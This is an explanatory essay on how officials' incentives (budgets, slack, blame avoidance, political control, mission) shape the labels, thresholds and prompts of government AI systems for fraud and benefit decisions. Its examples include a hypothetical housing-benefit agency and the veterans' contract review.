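# How bureaucratic incentives shape the objectives given to public-sector AI

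## What it means for a government AI system to have an objective

Government agencies use AI systems to help decide which tax returns to audit, which benefit claims to refuse and which workplaces to inspect. Some of these systems are statistical models that give every case a score. Others are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, follow written instructions, and can flag what looks wrong in a case file. For both kinds, someone has to decide what the system should look for. The people who decide work in organisations that have to defend their budgets, meet targets and answer to ministers. Their bureaucratic incentives are the rewards and penalties of their jobs, such as next year's funding, a promotion, a renewed contract or bad press.

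An objective is the quantity that people build, tune or pay a system to maximise or minimise. The European Commission, in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), says that objectives can be explicit or implicit. A developer encodes an explicit objective, for instance as a cost function that the software minimises. An implicit objective is not written down, so an observer has to deduce it from the system's behaviour or its training data. The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. A fraud model might have the objective of predicting which old cases ended with money recovered, while its purpose is to protect public funds, and it can predict old cases very well without protecting much money. The OECD, whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed, holds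 that one can always trace the setting of objectives back to a human, even when the objectives are implicit, so it makes sense to ask who that human was and what they stood to gain.

Agencies rarely have a direct measurement of what they want. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how practitioners turn a vague goal into a variable that a model can predict, and how they use a stand-in, or proxy, when nobody has measured the real thing. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called the label. In policing software, for example, the label is often an arrest, which is a proxy for a crime.

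A scoring model only ranks or rates cases, and the agency acts on those that score above a threshold. A false positive is a person or claim that the agency wrongly flags, refuses or accuses. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the opposite.

### From the statute to the caseworker's screen

Suppose a country's benefits agency buys a tool that scores each housing benefit claim for likely fraud. A series of delegations links the law to the claimant. In each, one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), which carries it out with its own aims and knowledge.

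Parliament first passes an act that requires the ministry to help households below an income limit with the rent and to stop payments to people who do not qualify. The act does not rank these two duties. Some voters want poor families housed and others want cheats caught, so legislators lose little support by leaving the ranking open.

The ministry fills the gap at budget time. Finance officials want a figure to subtract from next year's spending, and the benefits minister, who wants to keep other programmes intact, offers them a savings target for fraud and error. Only one of the act's two duties now has a number attached. When the agency finds a tenant who has received too little, spending rises and the minister moves further from the target.

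The agency's chief executive, whose job and staffing depend on that target, needs a figure to report every month, and the value of the overpayments that investigators record is already available. The value that survives appeal would be a better performance measure, but appeals can take a year and the minister wants figures sooner. Purchasing staff write the contract. They earn credit for an award that is on time, within budget and safe from a lawsuit by the losing bidder, so they have reason to prefer a requirement that anybody can check. They ask for a tool that finds more overpayments per hundred investigations than investigators find without it, and they tie the vendor's payment and renewal to that figure.

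At the vendor, a data scientist has to turn the requirement into something a model can learn. The agency's files contain a suitable yes-or-no field, which shows whether an overpayment was recorded when a case was closed. That field becomes the label. It is a loose proxy for fraud because it includes honest mistakes, errors by the agency's own clerks, and findings that a tribunal later threw out. It also exists only for people whom investigators once chose to examine. The data scientist is rewarded for accuracy on test data by the delivery date, and these problems won't show up in the test. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same flawed process produced the labels for training and testing, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes, because the accuracy figure measures how well it predicts the label.

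Someone else in the chain might catch a problem with the choice of target variable, but *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for teaching about this choice, gives a reason to doubt it. Developers often take the variable as given and worry about data quality and accuracy, while managers outside the technical team do not understand what the choice implies or do not know that anyone made it.

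An operations manager at the agency sets the threshold. The manager's appraisal depends on recorded overpayments and on keeping the investigators busy, and both are reasons to lower the threshold until the investigators have no hours left. A false positive takes up some staff time. It may also leave a family without rent money while somebody checks, but the agency's budget doesn't record that harm.

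Finally, a caseworker with a weekly quota of closed cases sees the flag. Suspending the payment takes one click, while clearing the flag requires a written justification and, if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, an awkward talk with a supervisor. When a claimant doesn't answer the agency's letter in time, the caseworker closes the case and records an overpayment. That record goes into the files the vendor will use to train the next version.

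Each person involved did a fair job on the work their own superior could see, and none of them intended to take rent money from people entitled to it.

### The same chain in American food aid

A 2025 federal budget law gave US states a strong reason to care about their payment error rate in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. The federal government has historically paid for the benefits, while the states decide who gets how much. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that, from October 2027, a state whose error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the benefit bill itself, starting at 5% of its total SNAP benefits. A state that issues $1 billion a year would owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9% and at least $50 million at 6%.

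The error rate is a fairly good measure. State auditors draw a random sample of households each month, interview them again and work out what each should have received. Because the cases are chosen at random, the audit shows true error rates, which the invented agency's files cannot. The rate also adds underpayments to overpayments, so a state can't lower its rate by underpaying people. But the sample includes only households that receive benefits, so wrongly turning a family away doesn't raise the rate. According to Chohlas-Wood, some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the new costs.

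Many states already use predictive models to choose cases for a second look. In the model that Chohlas-Wood simulates, the label marks whether a benefit differs from the correct amount by more than the federal tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. The training data leave out households that auditors found wholly ineligible, because the public files omit them. Payments to those households count in the official rate, so the label is slightly narrower than the measure that will determine what the state pays. Reviewers in the simulation start with the riskiest case and work down the list until their time runs out, so the staffing budget sets the cut-off rather than a fixed threshold.

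What a flag leads to matters as much as how the model produces it. In this scheme, an experienced reviewer checks the case before any money goes out and returns mistakes to the caseworker for correction, whether they would have paid the claimant too much or too little. In the version where a language model raises the flags, the simulation assumes that each flag takes five minutes to check, whether or not it is right. Such a false positive does little harm to anyone, provided the review does not delay the benefit. An equally accurate model would do far more damage in the invented housing agency.

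### Instructions in place of labels

Language models do not need a label of this kind. Chohlas-Wood proposes a design in which the model would compare the documents in a file with what the caseworker entered and check the result against the state's written policy instructions. The instruction text (the "prompt") therefore defines what counts as a hit, as the label does in a scoring model. Its wording also replaces the threshold, because it determines how readily the model flags a doubtful case.

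A 2025 review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows both. President Trump had ordered the department to review all of its contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, wrote a script that told a language model to mark as "munchable" any contract that did not directly support patient care. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the prompts and showed them to experts. The prompts did not define key terms such as "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant", and the model flagged contracts for internet service and for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. Lavingia said one passage was most likely written during a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification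 prompted by a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, and none with contracts it had flagged wrongly. In a scoring model, this would be equivalent to repeatedly lowering the threshold.

The department called this use of AI a commonsense precedent, and Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review. But Lavingia had handed over the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and many people inside the department said they could not tell who made the final decisions.

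Instructions can also bring labels back in. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on the records of simulated companies, and one task asks the agent to find delivery couriers who steal orders. A longer version of the prompt recommended using the company's past enforcement decisions as a guide to recognizing thieves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used those decisions as its labels, built several models on them and reached an AUC of 0.932. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.) This high score measured agreement with past enforcement, which was reliable in only one direction, and the company's data contained better evidence. GPT-6 Astra's note called the labels proxies, but a busy manager would probably have noticed only the score.

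The vendor's training fills in whatever the agency's instructions leave open. The DOGE prompt told the model to flag diversity programmes without defining them, so the model relied on what it had already learned. Agencies can read their own prompts in full but usually know much less about the training. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, lets agencies ask vendors how training affected a model's factual accuracy and what standing instructions the model has before the agency adds its own. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and warns that resellers may have little information to pass on. Agencies are to make compliance a condition of payment, but the test is whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, and a model could pass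 it and still refuse claims that should be approved.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People noticed long before AI that a proxy can stop working once somebody's reward depends on it. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, hoping to control inflation. Each tended to choose whichever measure of money had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once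 somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is quoted in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* (Hood and Piotrowska).

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, the law's originator calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also makes a point that Strathern's version omits. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, but the authorities who set it also want to show success, and may ignore distortions they see in the figures. In the housing example, the minister has no more reason than the caseworker to ask how many recorded overpayments were real.

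The American psychologist Donald Campbell had separately reached a similar idea. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper first given in Hungary in 1974, he held that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart. Police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes solved could corrupt the statistic by leaving complaints unrecorded. They could also distort justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to many unsolved burglaries, some of them probably committed by other people.

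Neither law specifies how often targets misfire. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and thought that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant. Each target has to be studied individually to find out how badly it misfires and whether it still does more good than harm.

### Whose interests

Judging whether an objective departs from citizens' interests requires some idea of what those interests are, and citizens disagree about them. A tenant waiting for rent money and a taxpayer angry about fraud want different thresholds, and many people are both. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to optimise its tax system for the single goal of reducing economic inequality. They think such a system is possible, but that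 it would work by excluding citizens' other political values, and that science cannot choose the goal. They also see an advantage in optimisation, because it forces a government to write down its goals, which the public can then debate. This is true only if the public can see where the goals were written down, and in the housing example they were written partly in a database field.

An objective can be judged by three standards without first settling every such dispute. One is the purpose stated in law. It has the authority of a vote, but statutes often contain several purposes, as the housing act does, and a tool that serves only one of them does not fully meet this standard.

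People's legal entitlements also constrain what a government AI system can pursue. These include the benefit itself for those who qualify, a chance to answer an accusation, and privacy. A government cannot make up for denying them by saving money elsewhere. They can also override a statute. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind a welfare-fraud detection system because it breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*).

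The remaining measure is total costs and benefits, including those outside the agency's budget. For the housing tool, the costs include the evicted family's losses, the city's spending on emergency shelter and the tribunal's time. The benefits include the fraud that the tool deters and whatever else the recovered money pays for.

A tool can do well by one standard and fail another. If it recovers far more than it costs anyone, but does so by stopping payments before claimants can reply, it does well on total costs and benefits but fails on entitlements. The tool in the invented example, as its agency runs it, probably fails on all three standards.

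## What theories of bureaucracy predict about the goals agencies set

In the example of the invented housing agency, we assumed that the minister wanted savings and the chief executive wanted a figure to report every month. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about what officials want, and the same agency would ask for quite different AI systems depending on who is right. Most of these scholars never wrote about AI, so we have to infer the implications for it from their assumptions.

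### Officials who want bigger budgets

William Niskanen, an American economist and former Department of Defense analyst, assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible total budget. He argued that an official's salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the budget. So does the ability to change things, so even an official who cares mainly about the public interest would want a large budget. His book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) turned this idea into the best-known formal model of bureaucracy.

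In the model, a legislature values a bureau's output, Q, at aQ − bQ² and will pay up to that amount. Producing the output costs cQ + dQ². The constants a, b, c and d are all positive, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before and costs more. Only the bureau knows the costs. It offers the legislature a set output for a set budget, and the legislature must accept or get nothing. As Friedman describes it in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau finds the largest output it can deliver for just under what the legislature thinks it is worth, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

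The efficient output is the one at which value exceeds cost by the most. The difference between them is (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q², which peaks when its slope, (a − c) − 2(b + d)Q, is zero, so the efficient output is (a − c) / (2(b + d)). The bureau's head doesn't care how large the difference is, but it can't be negative because the budget has to cover the costs. The bureau therefore expands until the difference falls back to zero, at (a − c) / (b + d), which is twice the efficient output. The second half of this output costs more than it is worth, and the loss cancels everything the public gained from the first half.

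Suppose Q counts thousands of benefit investigations, with a = $100, b = $1, c = $20 and d = $1. The efficient number is 20,000 investigations, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $0.8 million. The bureau carries out 40,000, which are worth $2.4 million and cost $2.4 million. The last investigation costs $100 and is worth $20. The bureau has no idle staff and does each investigation as cheaply as possible, so an auditor looking for waste would find none, even though the bureau does twice the efficient number of investigations.

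This doubling happens only in what Niskanen called a budget-constrained bureau, where costs limit output. The legislature's valuation peaks at Q = a/2b, here 50,000 investigations, and the budget would shrink if the bureau did more. If an AI tool makes every investigation cost $20, the efficient number rises to 40,000. The bureau conducts 50,000 and receives $2.5 million for work that costs $1 million, and the remaining $1.5 million is what Niskanen called "fat". The tool has cut the average cost of an investigation by two thirds, but the budget has risen slightly. Further cost reductions would change neither the output nor the budget, so the bureau's head would lose interest in them.

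Niskanen's own numerical example from 1968 has a smaller overshoot: the bureau produces 166.7 units, against 100 for a competitive industry. Costs rise in this example because a growing bureau pays its suppliers higher prices, and he counted the suppliers' gain as a benefit. He concluded that suppliers have good reason to lobby for the bureau's growth, and AI vendors are now among those suppliers. He also mentioned a preliminary analysis by the economist Louis De Alessi suggesting that bureaucrats would prefer capital-intensive methods, which would presumably include software.

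A budget-maximising official would want an AI system that expands whatever the legislature pays for. If legislators pay for fraud control, the objective would be the number or value of overpayments found, with no deduction for the cost of finding them or the harm done by false positives. The agency would lower the threshold for flagging a case until its budget could not cover one more. The official would also like a model that estimates a large pool of undetected fraud, since Niskanen expected bureaus to put a lot of effort into promoting demand for their services. The official has no inherent preference for punitive tools, and would buy one that finds eligible families who haven't applied if legislators paid for each family the agency reached.

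### Officials who want slack

Niskanen's model predicted that the typical bureau produces too much but does so efficiently. In *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, Weimer (2013) recalls from Niskanen's evening seminars that the economist was troubled by this result, which didn't match what he had seen in government. Two Quebec scholars, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, had addressed the problem in 1974 by proposing that officials also value the discretionary surplus, meaning the gap between the budget and the lowest possible cost of the output. Civil service rules stop officials from pocketing this money, but they can spend it on extra staff and nicer offices, or use it to avoid having to manage very hard.

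Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, built the idea into his own model. The official's satisfaction is proportional to output to the power u times surplus to the power s, where u and s are the weights the official puts on each. The official chooses (u + s)/(u + 2s) times the output of a pure budget maximiser. With no weight on surplus, the fraction is 1 and the investigations bureau carries out 40,000 investigations, as before. With no weight on output, the fraction is one half and the bureau carries out the efficient number, 20,000, but the legislature still pays $1.6 million for work that costs $0.8 million. Equal weights give about 26,700 investigations and a surplus of roughly $0.7 million.

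Twenty years later, in *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) dropped budget maximisation altogether and assumed that officials maximise the surplus, partly because later evidence had shown only a weak link between their salaries and the size of their budgets. He now thought that output might even be too low, and that officials share the surplus with the politicians who oversee them, for example by placing jobs and contracts where those politicians want them, in return for control of the rest. He allowed for "zealots", the economist Anthony Downs's term for officials devoted to their bureau's output, but wrote that in his experience as a zealot for efficiency, they usually lose.

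An official of this kind would want an AI system that makes each case easier to handle, so that the gap between the budget and the true cost of the work grows. The objective might be staff hours per closed case, or the number of cases that need a supervisor. The official would also keep quiet about the savings, because a finance ministry that learned the true cost of a case would cut next year's budget to match. The way to tell the two versions apart is to check whether the savings go into extra cases or stay in the agency as slack. Counting cases is not enough, because both officials handle more of them when AI makes them cheaper. If c in the example falls from $20 to $10, the budget maximiser goes from 40,000 investigations to 45,000, and the budget still only just covers the costs. An official who values only surplus goes from 20,000 to 22,500, but the slack grows from $0.8 million to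 about $1 million. The test fails if costs fall very far, as with the flat $20, because then even the budget maximiser has slack.

### How budget maximisation has fared against evidence

One way to test whether bureaus maximise their budgets is to see how spending responds to costs. If a bureau is already getting as much money as it can, a rise in the cost of each unit should reduce total spending on the service, so the price elasticity of demand should be at least one. *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare 1984) reports a survey of studies containing 19 such estimates, of which only 6 were above one. That would mean that most of the bureaus produced more than the amount that maximises their budgets, which no theory of self-interest explains very well. A possible explanation, suggested in the survey, is that most of the studies covered local governments, where the people who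 approve budgets know more and have more say than they do in national government.

Scholars disagree even on how to read individual studies. Conybeare cites a 1972 study of American state and local services by Thomas Borcherding and Robert Deacon as evidence against the hypothesis, except in education, health and hospitals. Niskanen, in his reassessment, cites the same study as mostly consistent with the hypothesis.

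Niskanen considered school budgets the strongest evidence for his general approach. In some American school districts, voters must either accept the school board's proposal or fall back on a budget fixed beforehand. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found that where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open, spending per pupil was about 15% higher than where it was sufficient. This is good evidence that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can extract money, but weaker evidence about career officials, because school boards made these offers.

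Blais and Dion's *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) brought together the first two decades of research, and Weimer calls the overall record mixed. Kiewiet's chapter in the book, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991), cites Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the public sector's growth. Officials seeking larger budgets might account for some of the rest, but so might politicians buying votes. Niskanen conceded that none of the available tests could separate the two explanations.

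Studies of what officials say they want have given the theory less support. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat*, compared senior American federal executives with the general public and found that the executives tended to want less government spending, even in areas their own departments handled. Officials might still give modest answers to a survey and fight hard for their own budgets. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, a 2006 study of the heads of US state agencies, found that many of them looked to the interests of wider groups in government and society instead of their own. These findings make budget maximisation a poor assumption to apply to every agency. The theory's claims about bargaining and hidden costs, which don't require officials to be greedy, have held up better.

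### Officials who want interesting work

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that Niskanen had misjudged what senior officials enjoy, and that they care most about the status and quality of their work. In his account, they like advising ministers in small units close to power and dislike running large offices full of routine. They therefore try to reorganise their bureaus, hand routine work to subordinate agencies or contract it out, and they may accept a smaller budget to do so.

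Dunleavy also distinguished between kinds of budget. An agency's core budget pays for its own staff and running costs. Its programme budget includes money that only passes through, such as benefits or grants to other public bodies. Senior officials gain little from a large programme budget. If the head of a benefits agency can win $10 million for a new analytics unit by promising to cut $100 million of benefit payments, the theory that officials want bigger budgets gives no clear prediction unless it specifies which budget they want to enlarge.

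A bureau-shaper would use an AI system to get rid of troublesome work. Senior officials would ask for a system that processes routine cases with as little of their attention as possible, and would gladly let a contractor or subordinate agency own it. They would spend little time on the label or the threshold, because these are the kind of operational detail they want to escape. Whoever wrote the contract would then set the objective, probably in terms that are easy to monitor from a distance.

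*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) tested Dunleavy's theory on the Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved much of the British government's operational work into separate agencies. It drew on interviews with 77 senior officials from four departments, 51 of them retired and 26 serving. The theory predicts that officials would have encouraged the reforms and ended up with less management to do. Marsh and colleagues concluded that politicians had played the main part in creating the agencies, and that senior officials now did more management than before. Some of the officials liked managing, and the most senior had never done much detailed policy work anyway, which fell to people several grades below them.

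One weakness of the interviews is that British civil servants are trained to credit decisions to ministers. Dunleavy relied on budget data, partly because people may misremember or misreport their motives. Still, it would be odd for officials to have engineered a reform that left them with more of the work they wanted to avoid, unless they miscalculated.

### What managers can observe

The political scientist James Q. Wilson focused more on what managers can see than on what officials want. His book *Bureaucracy* (1989) sorts agencies into four types, based on whether managers can observe the work their staff do, which he called outputs, and whether they can observe what that work achieves, which he called outcomes.

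In a production agency, managers can observe both the work and its results. Wilson's examples include a tax office and the branch of the US Social Security Administration that pays pensions. In a procedural agency, managers can observe the work but not its results. Commanders of a peacetime army, for example, can watch every drill and still not know whether the army would win. In a craft agency, the work is hard to observe but the results are clear. Inspectors may work alone in the field, but their managers can see whether they settled a violation. In a coping agency, managers can observe neither. A head teacher cannot sit in every classroom and cannot easily tell how much of what a pupil knows is due to a particular teacher.

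What an agency asks an AI system to optimise should then depend on the agency's type, because the system can learn only from recorded outcomes. A pension office can use the correct payment as its label, and a craft agency can use its results. A procedural agency has no results to use, so it will probably train its system to check whether staff followed the rules. A coping agency has the hardest problem, because its managers still want a number and will take whatever the database contains, such as arrests in policing. Economists' multitask model predicts that strong pressure on that number will draw effort away from work that nobody records.

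An agency can fit more than one type. The housing benefit agency can measure payments quickly but learns which fraud accusations were sound only after appeals, so it resembles a production agency when it makes payments and much less so when it pursues fraud. Kwak and Yu (2015), in *Agency Type and Budget Allocation*, set out to test Wilson's typology on US federal programmes. They reasoned that agencies can use measured output and transparent processes as hard evidence when they bargain for money. If so, an official in a coping agency has a reason to buy AI just because it generates counts. Software that logs every patrol or home visit turns a coping agency into a procedural one, because its activity becomes visible while its outcomes remain as hard to observe as before.

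### Officials and politicians who want to stay out of trouble

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so a politician who helps many people a little and hurts a few badly may well lose more support than they gain. Christopher Hood extended the idea to officials in *The Blame Game* (2011). He described how they present events favorably, shift responsibility to others, or choose policies and routines that leave little to be blamed for. One such routine replaces judgment with a fixed protocol, so that officials can always say they followed it.

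Suppose an official who wants to avoid blame receives blame M for ignoring a fraudster and F for accusing an innocent person. If the probability that a case is fraudulent is p, the expected blame is pM for ignoring it and (1 − p)F for acting on it. The official therefore minimizes expected blame by acting whenever p is above F/(F + M). If missing a fraudster brings nine times as much blame as accusing an innocent person, the threshold is 10%, and nine out of ten people in cases at that threshold are innocent. If a scandal then makes the blame for both errors equal, the threshold rises to 50%, even though nothing about the claimants has changed.

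The same formula gives the right threshold for the public if M and F stand for the full harm that each error does to everyone. Blame therefore leads an agency to the right threshold if it is proportional to harm, but there are reasons to doubt that it usually is. A journalist can tell in one sentence the story of a man who claimed benefits for six invented children. A wrongly accused family has to persuade somebody that it is honest, and until it does, the agency may count the case as a success. Scandals such as Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands can make wrongful accusations draw more blame than missed fraud, at least for a while.

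The wish to avoid blame also affects who appears to be in charge. An official who wants to avoid blame will prefer a system that other agencies already use and an objective that a vendor or a ministry wrote. Keeping a junior caseworker formally responsible for each decision also protects the official, because the caseworker can be blamed when the system is wrong. But this arrangement has a drawback for the official. Reviewers who overrule the system and turn out to be mistaken can't defend themselves by saying they followed protocol, so they will probably agree with the system most of the time, even where they know better.

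### Legislators and ministers

In all of these accounts, officials have room to pursue their own goals, but other scholars doubt that they have much. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators steer agencies by writing the procedures in advance. Watching every decision would take too long, and punishing an agency afterwards is difficult and may not undo the damage. So legislators specify in law whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs and who bears the burden of proof. These rules favour the groups whose support passed the law, and continue to do so after the legislators who wrote them have left.

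A burden of proof works much like a threshold. If the law requires the housing agency to prove an overpayment before it stops the rent money, a score of 30% is not enough to act on, even if the operations manager wants to. That score may be enough if claimants must prove their innocence. On this view, the coalition behind the statute would set the AI system's objective, and officials would fill in details.

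McCubbins also argued, with Thomas Schwartz, that legislators mostly learn of problems through "fire alarms", which are complaints from affected groups, rather than "police patrols", in which they look for problems themselves. Relying on complaints saves legislators a lot of time, but groups with lawyers and lobbyists can complain more easily. An agency under this kind of oversight would be more careful about false positives among hospitals and landlords than among tenants who move often and distrust officials, and its average error rate could still look fine.

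Miller and Moe (1983) used Niskanen's equations to show how much a bureau's output depends on the legislature. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* keeps his budget-maximising official but lets a legislative committee, with the same preferences as the whole legislature, bargain over a flat price per unit. In the paper's example, a bureau carries out investigations. If the committee first reveals how much it would buy at each price, the bureau asks for $50 an investigation and does 25,000 of them. If the committee hides its demand and makes the bureau state its costs first, the bureau does best by reporting them truthfully, and the committee buys the efficient number, 20,000 at $40 each. Under Niskanen's assumptions, the same bureau would have produced 40,000. A private monopoly contractor, which maximises profit instead of budget, would supply only about 13,300 under either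 kind of bargaining.

These results assume that the committee wants what the legislature wants and that the legislature values output correctly. Niskanen thought that real committees attract members who especially favour the programmes they oversee. In his reassessment, he accepted that much of what people blame on bureaus comes from legislative rules, and he compared asking which side is responsible to asking which blade of the scissors cuts.

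Presidents and ministers have their own ways to control agencies. Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown, describes how the White House budget office uses the budget to control agencies' policies. Marsh and colleagues' finding about the Next Steps reforms also suggests political control, as does the review of veterans' contracts. In that review, the president set the 30-day deadline and a unit created to cut costs wrote the prompts. Career officials had little to do with what the system looked for. If politicians set the goals, an AI system's objective should change soon after a new minister arrives or a government announces a savings pledge, even if the staff and the statute stay the same.

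### Officials who believe in the work

Many people take government jobs because they care about what the agency does. James Perry and Lois Wise called this public service motivation in a 1990 article, and included a sense of duty, compassion and an attraction to making policy among its sources. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak built an economic model of the idea in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), in which organisations have missions and workers differ in which missions they care about. A worker whose values match the mission works hard without a large bonus, so a well-matched organisation gets more done with weaker financial incentives. But people who chose an agency for its mission will resist changes to that mission.

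This is the strongest challenge to the assumption that officials serve themselves. It implies that motivated staff at the housing agency would object to a label that counts clerical errors as fraud. They might insist on counting only the overpayments that survive appeal, even though this makes their own figures look worse. But in the model in *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020), presidents who impose policy from the centre discourage officials who care about policy, and some of these officials resign. Moderates are the most likely to leave, while more extreme officials may stay and wait for the next president. An agency could therefore lose the staff who would have challenged a bad objective at about the time a politician imposes one.

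An agency's mission can differ from the public interest. A fraud unit recruits people who hate fraud, and they may sincerely build a system that finds as much of it as possible, using a low threshold and ignoring the effect on the families it accuses. From outside, their system would look just like a budget maximiser's. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to see how the unit responds to good evidence that hurts its interests. For example, a unit that wants to stop fraud has reason to run random audits even if they might show that fraud is rarer than it has claimed, while a budget maximiser has reason to avoid them.

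### What changes when the agent is an AI system

A few scholars have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, model an agency director who gains from the size of the organisation, measured as routine staff plus expert staff plus θ times the agency's stock of AI. The director also benefits somewhat from better services, but is worse off the more the system costs and the more political trouble it causes. The parameter θ represents how far budget authorities accept AI as a reason for a larger budget. If θ is zero, the director buys AI only as far as better services justify the cost and the trouble. If θ is positive, the director buys more than that, because AI also helps to justify a larger budget. The model includes a political overseer who also values services but worries about taxes, opposition to automation and visible changes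 in staff numbers.

The model determines how much AI an agency adopts but not what the AI is for, because "output" in the model is a single quantity that both sides want more of. In the accompanying data on US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in an agency's exposure to AI was associated with a fall of 1.42 percentage points in the share of routine jobs. But exposure here means how suitable an agency's occupations are for AI, based on fixed scores, so it changes only when the mix of jobs changes. Pieroni and Rossello Roig state that it doesn't measure whether anybody used AI.

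In *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr treat government AI as a form of delegation. They ask whether people can understand the system's decisions, whether the government could take the task back, and whether citizens can challenge the results. In their survey experiment on tax, welfare and policing, descriptions of efficiency gains raised trust but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions emphasized the risks of delegating. The experiment measured opinions, so it is evidence of how much blame an agency can expect, but it is little evidence of what agencies do. Wuttke and his colleagues also warn that early success can hide long-term drawbacks. By the time an agency wants to change the objective, it may have lost the staff who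 could do the work without the system.

AI could plausibly reduce the whole problem. Theories of self-interested officials assume that officials have discretion, and a caseworker with discretion can pick easy cases to meet a quota, favour an acquaintance or put off an unpleasant file. A scoring model has no quota to meet and gives identical files identical scores. It can also record each decision, which makes slack harder to hide. If a bureau gets its power from knowing costs that the legislature doesn't, as Niskanen argues, giving auditors detailed logs should weaken that power.

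But someone still chooses the label and the threshold. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this as a move from street-level bureaucracy, in which caseworkers decide, to system-level bureaucracy, in which the designers do. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect much more capable AI to extend this move by automating the discretionary decisions inside agencies that earlier software left to people. The biases of 500 caseworkers partly cancel out because some are lenient and others harsh, whereas one badly chosen threshold affects every claimant in the same direction. An outsider can inspect one threshold far more easily than 500 people's habits, though, so whether automation leaves less room for self-serving choices depends mainly on whether anyone outside the agency can see the settings.

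Officials also keep some discretion over how to act on a system's output. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a tool that flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Even after inspectors confirmed that a flagged firm did not exist, the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. A budget maximiser would be unlikely to neglect such easy cases. The neglect looks more like slack, or perhaps like the result of managers never having needed to think about what should happen after a flag.

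### Telling the theories apart

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same agency, and a low threshold alone is consistent with at least three of them. Better evidence comes from observing what happens after a change in, for example, the cost of a case, the minister or news coverage.

| Theory | What the AI system would optimise | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence against it |
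|---|---|---|---|
| Budget maximising | The volume of whatever legislators fund, with no deduction for costs or false positives | AI makes cases somewhat cheaper, and the agency adds cases until its budget only just covers them | Officials volunteer the savings to the finance ministry |
| Discretionary surplus | Staff effort per case, so that the budget exceeds the true cost by more | Cases get somewhat cheaper and the gap between budget and true cost widens, while officials keep cost data private | Officials publish the true cost of a case, or spend the whole saving on extra cases |
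| Bureau-shaping | Routine processing that needs no senior attention | Senior officials move the system to an outside body, even if their own budget shrinks | Senior officials choose the label and threshold themselves |
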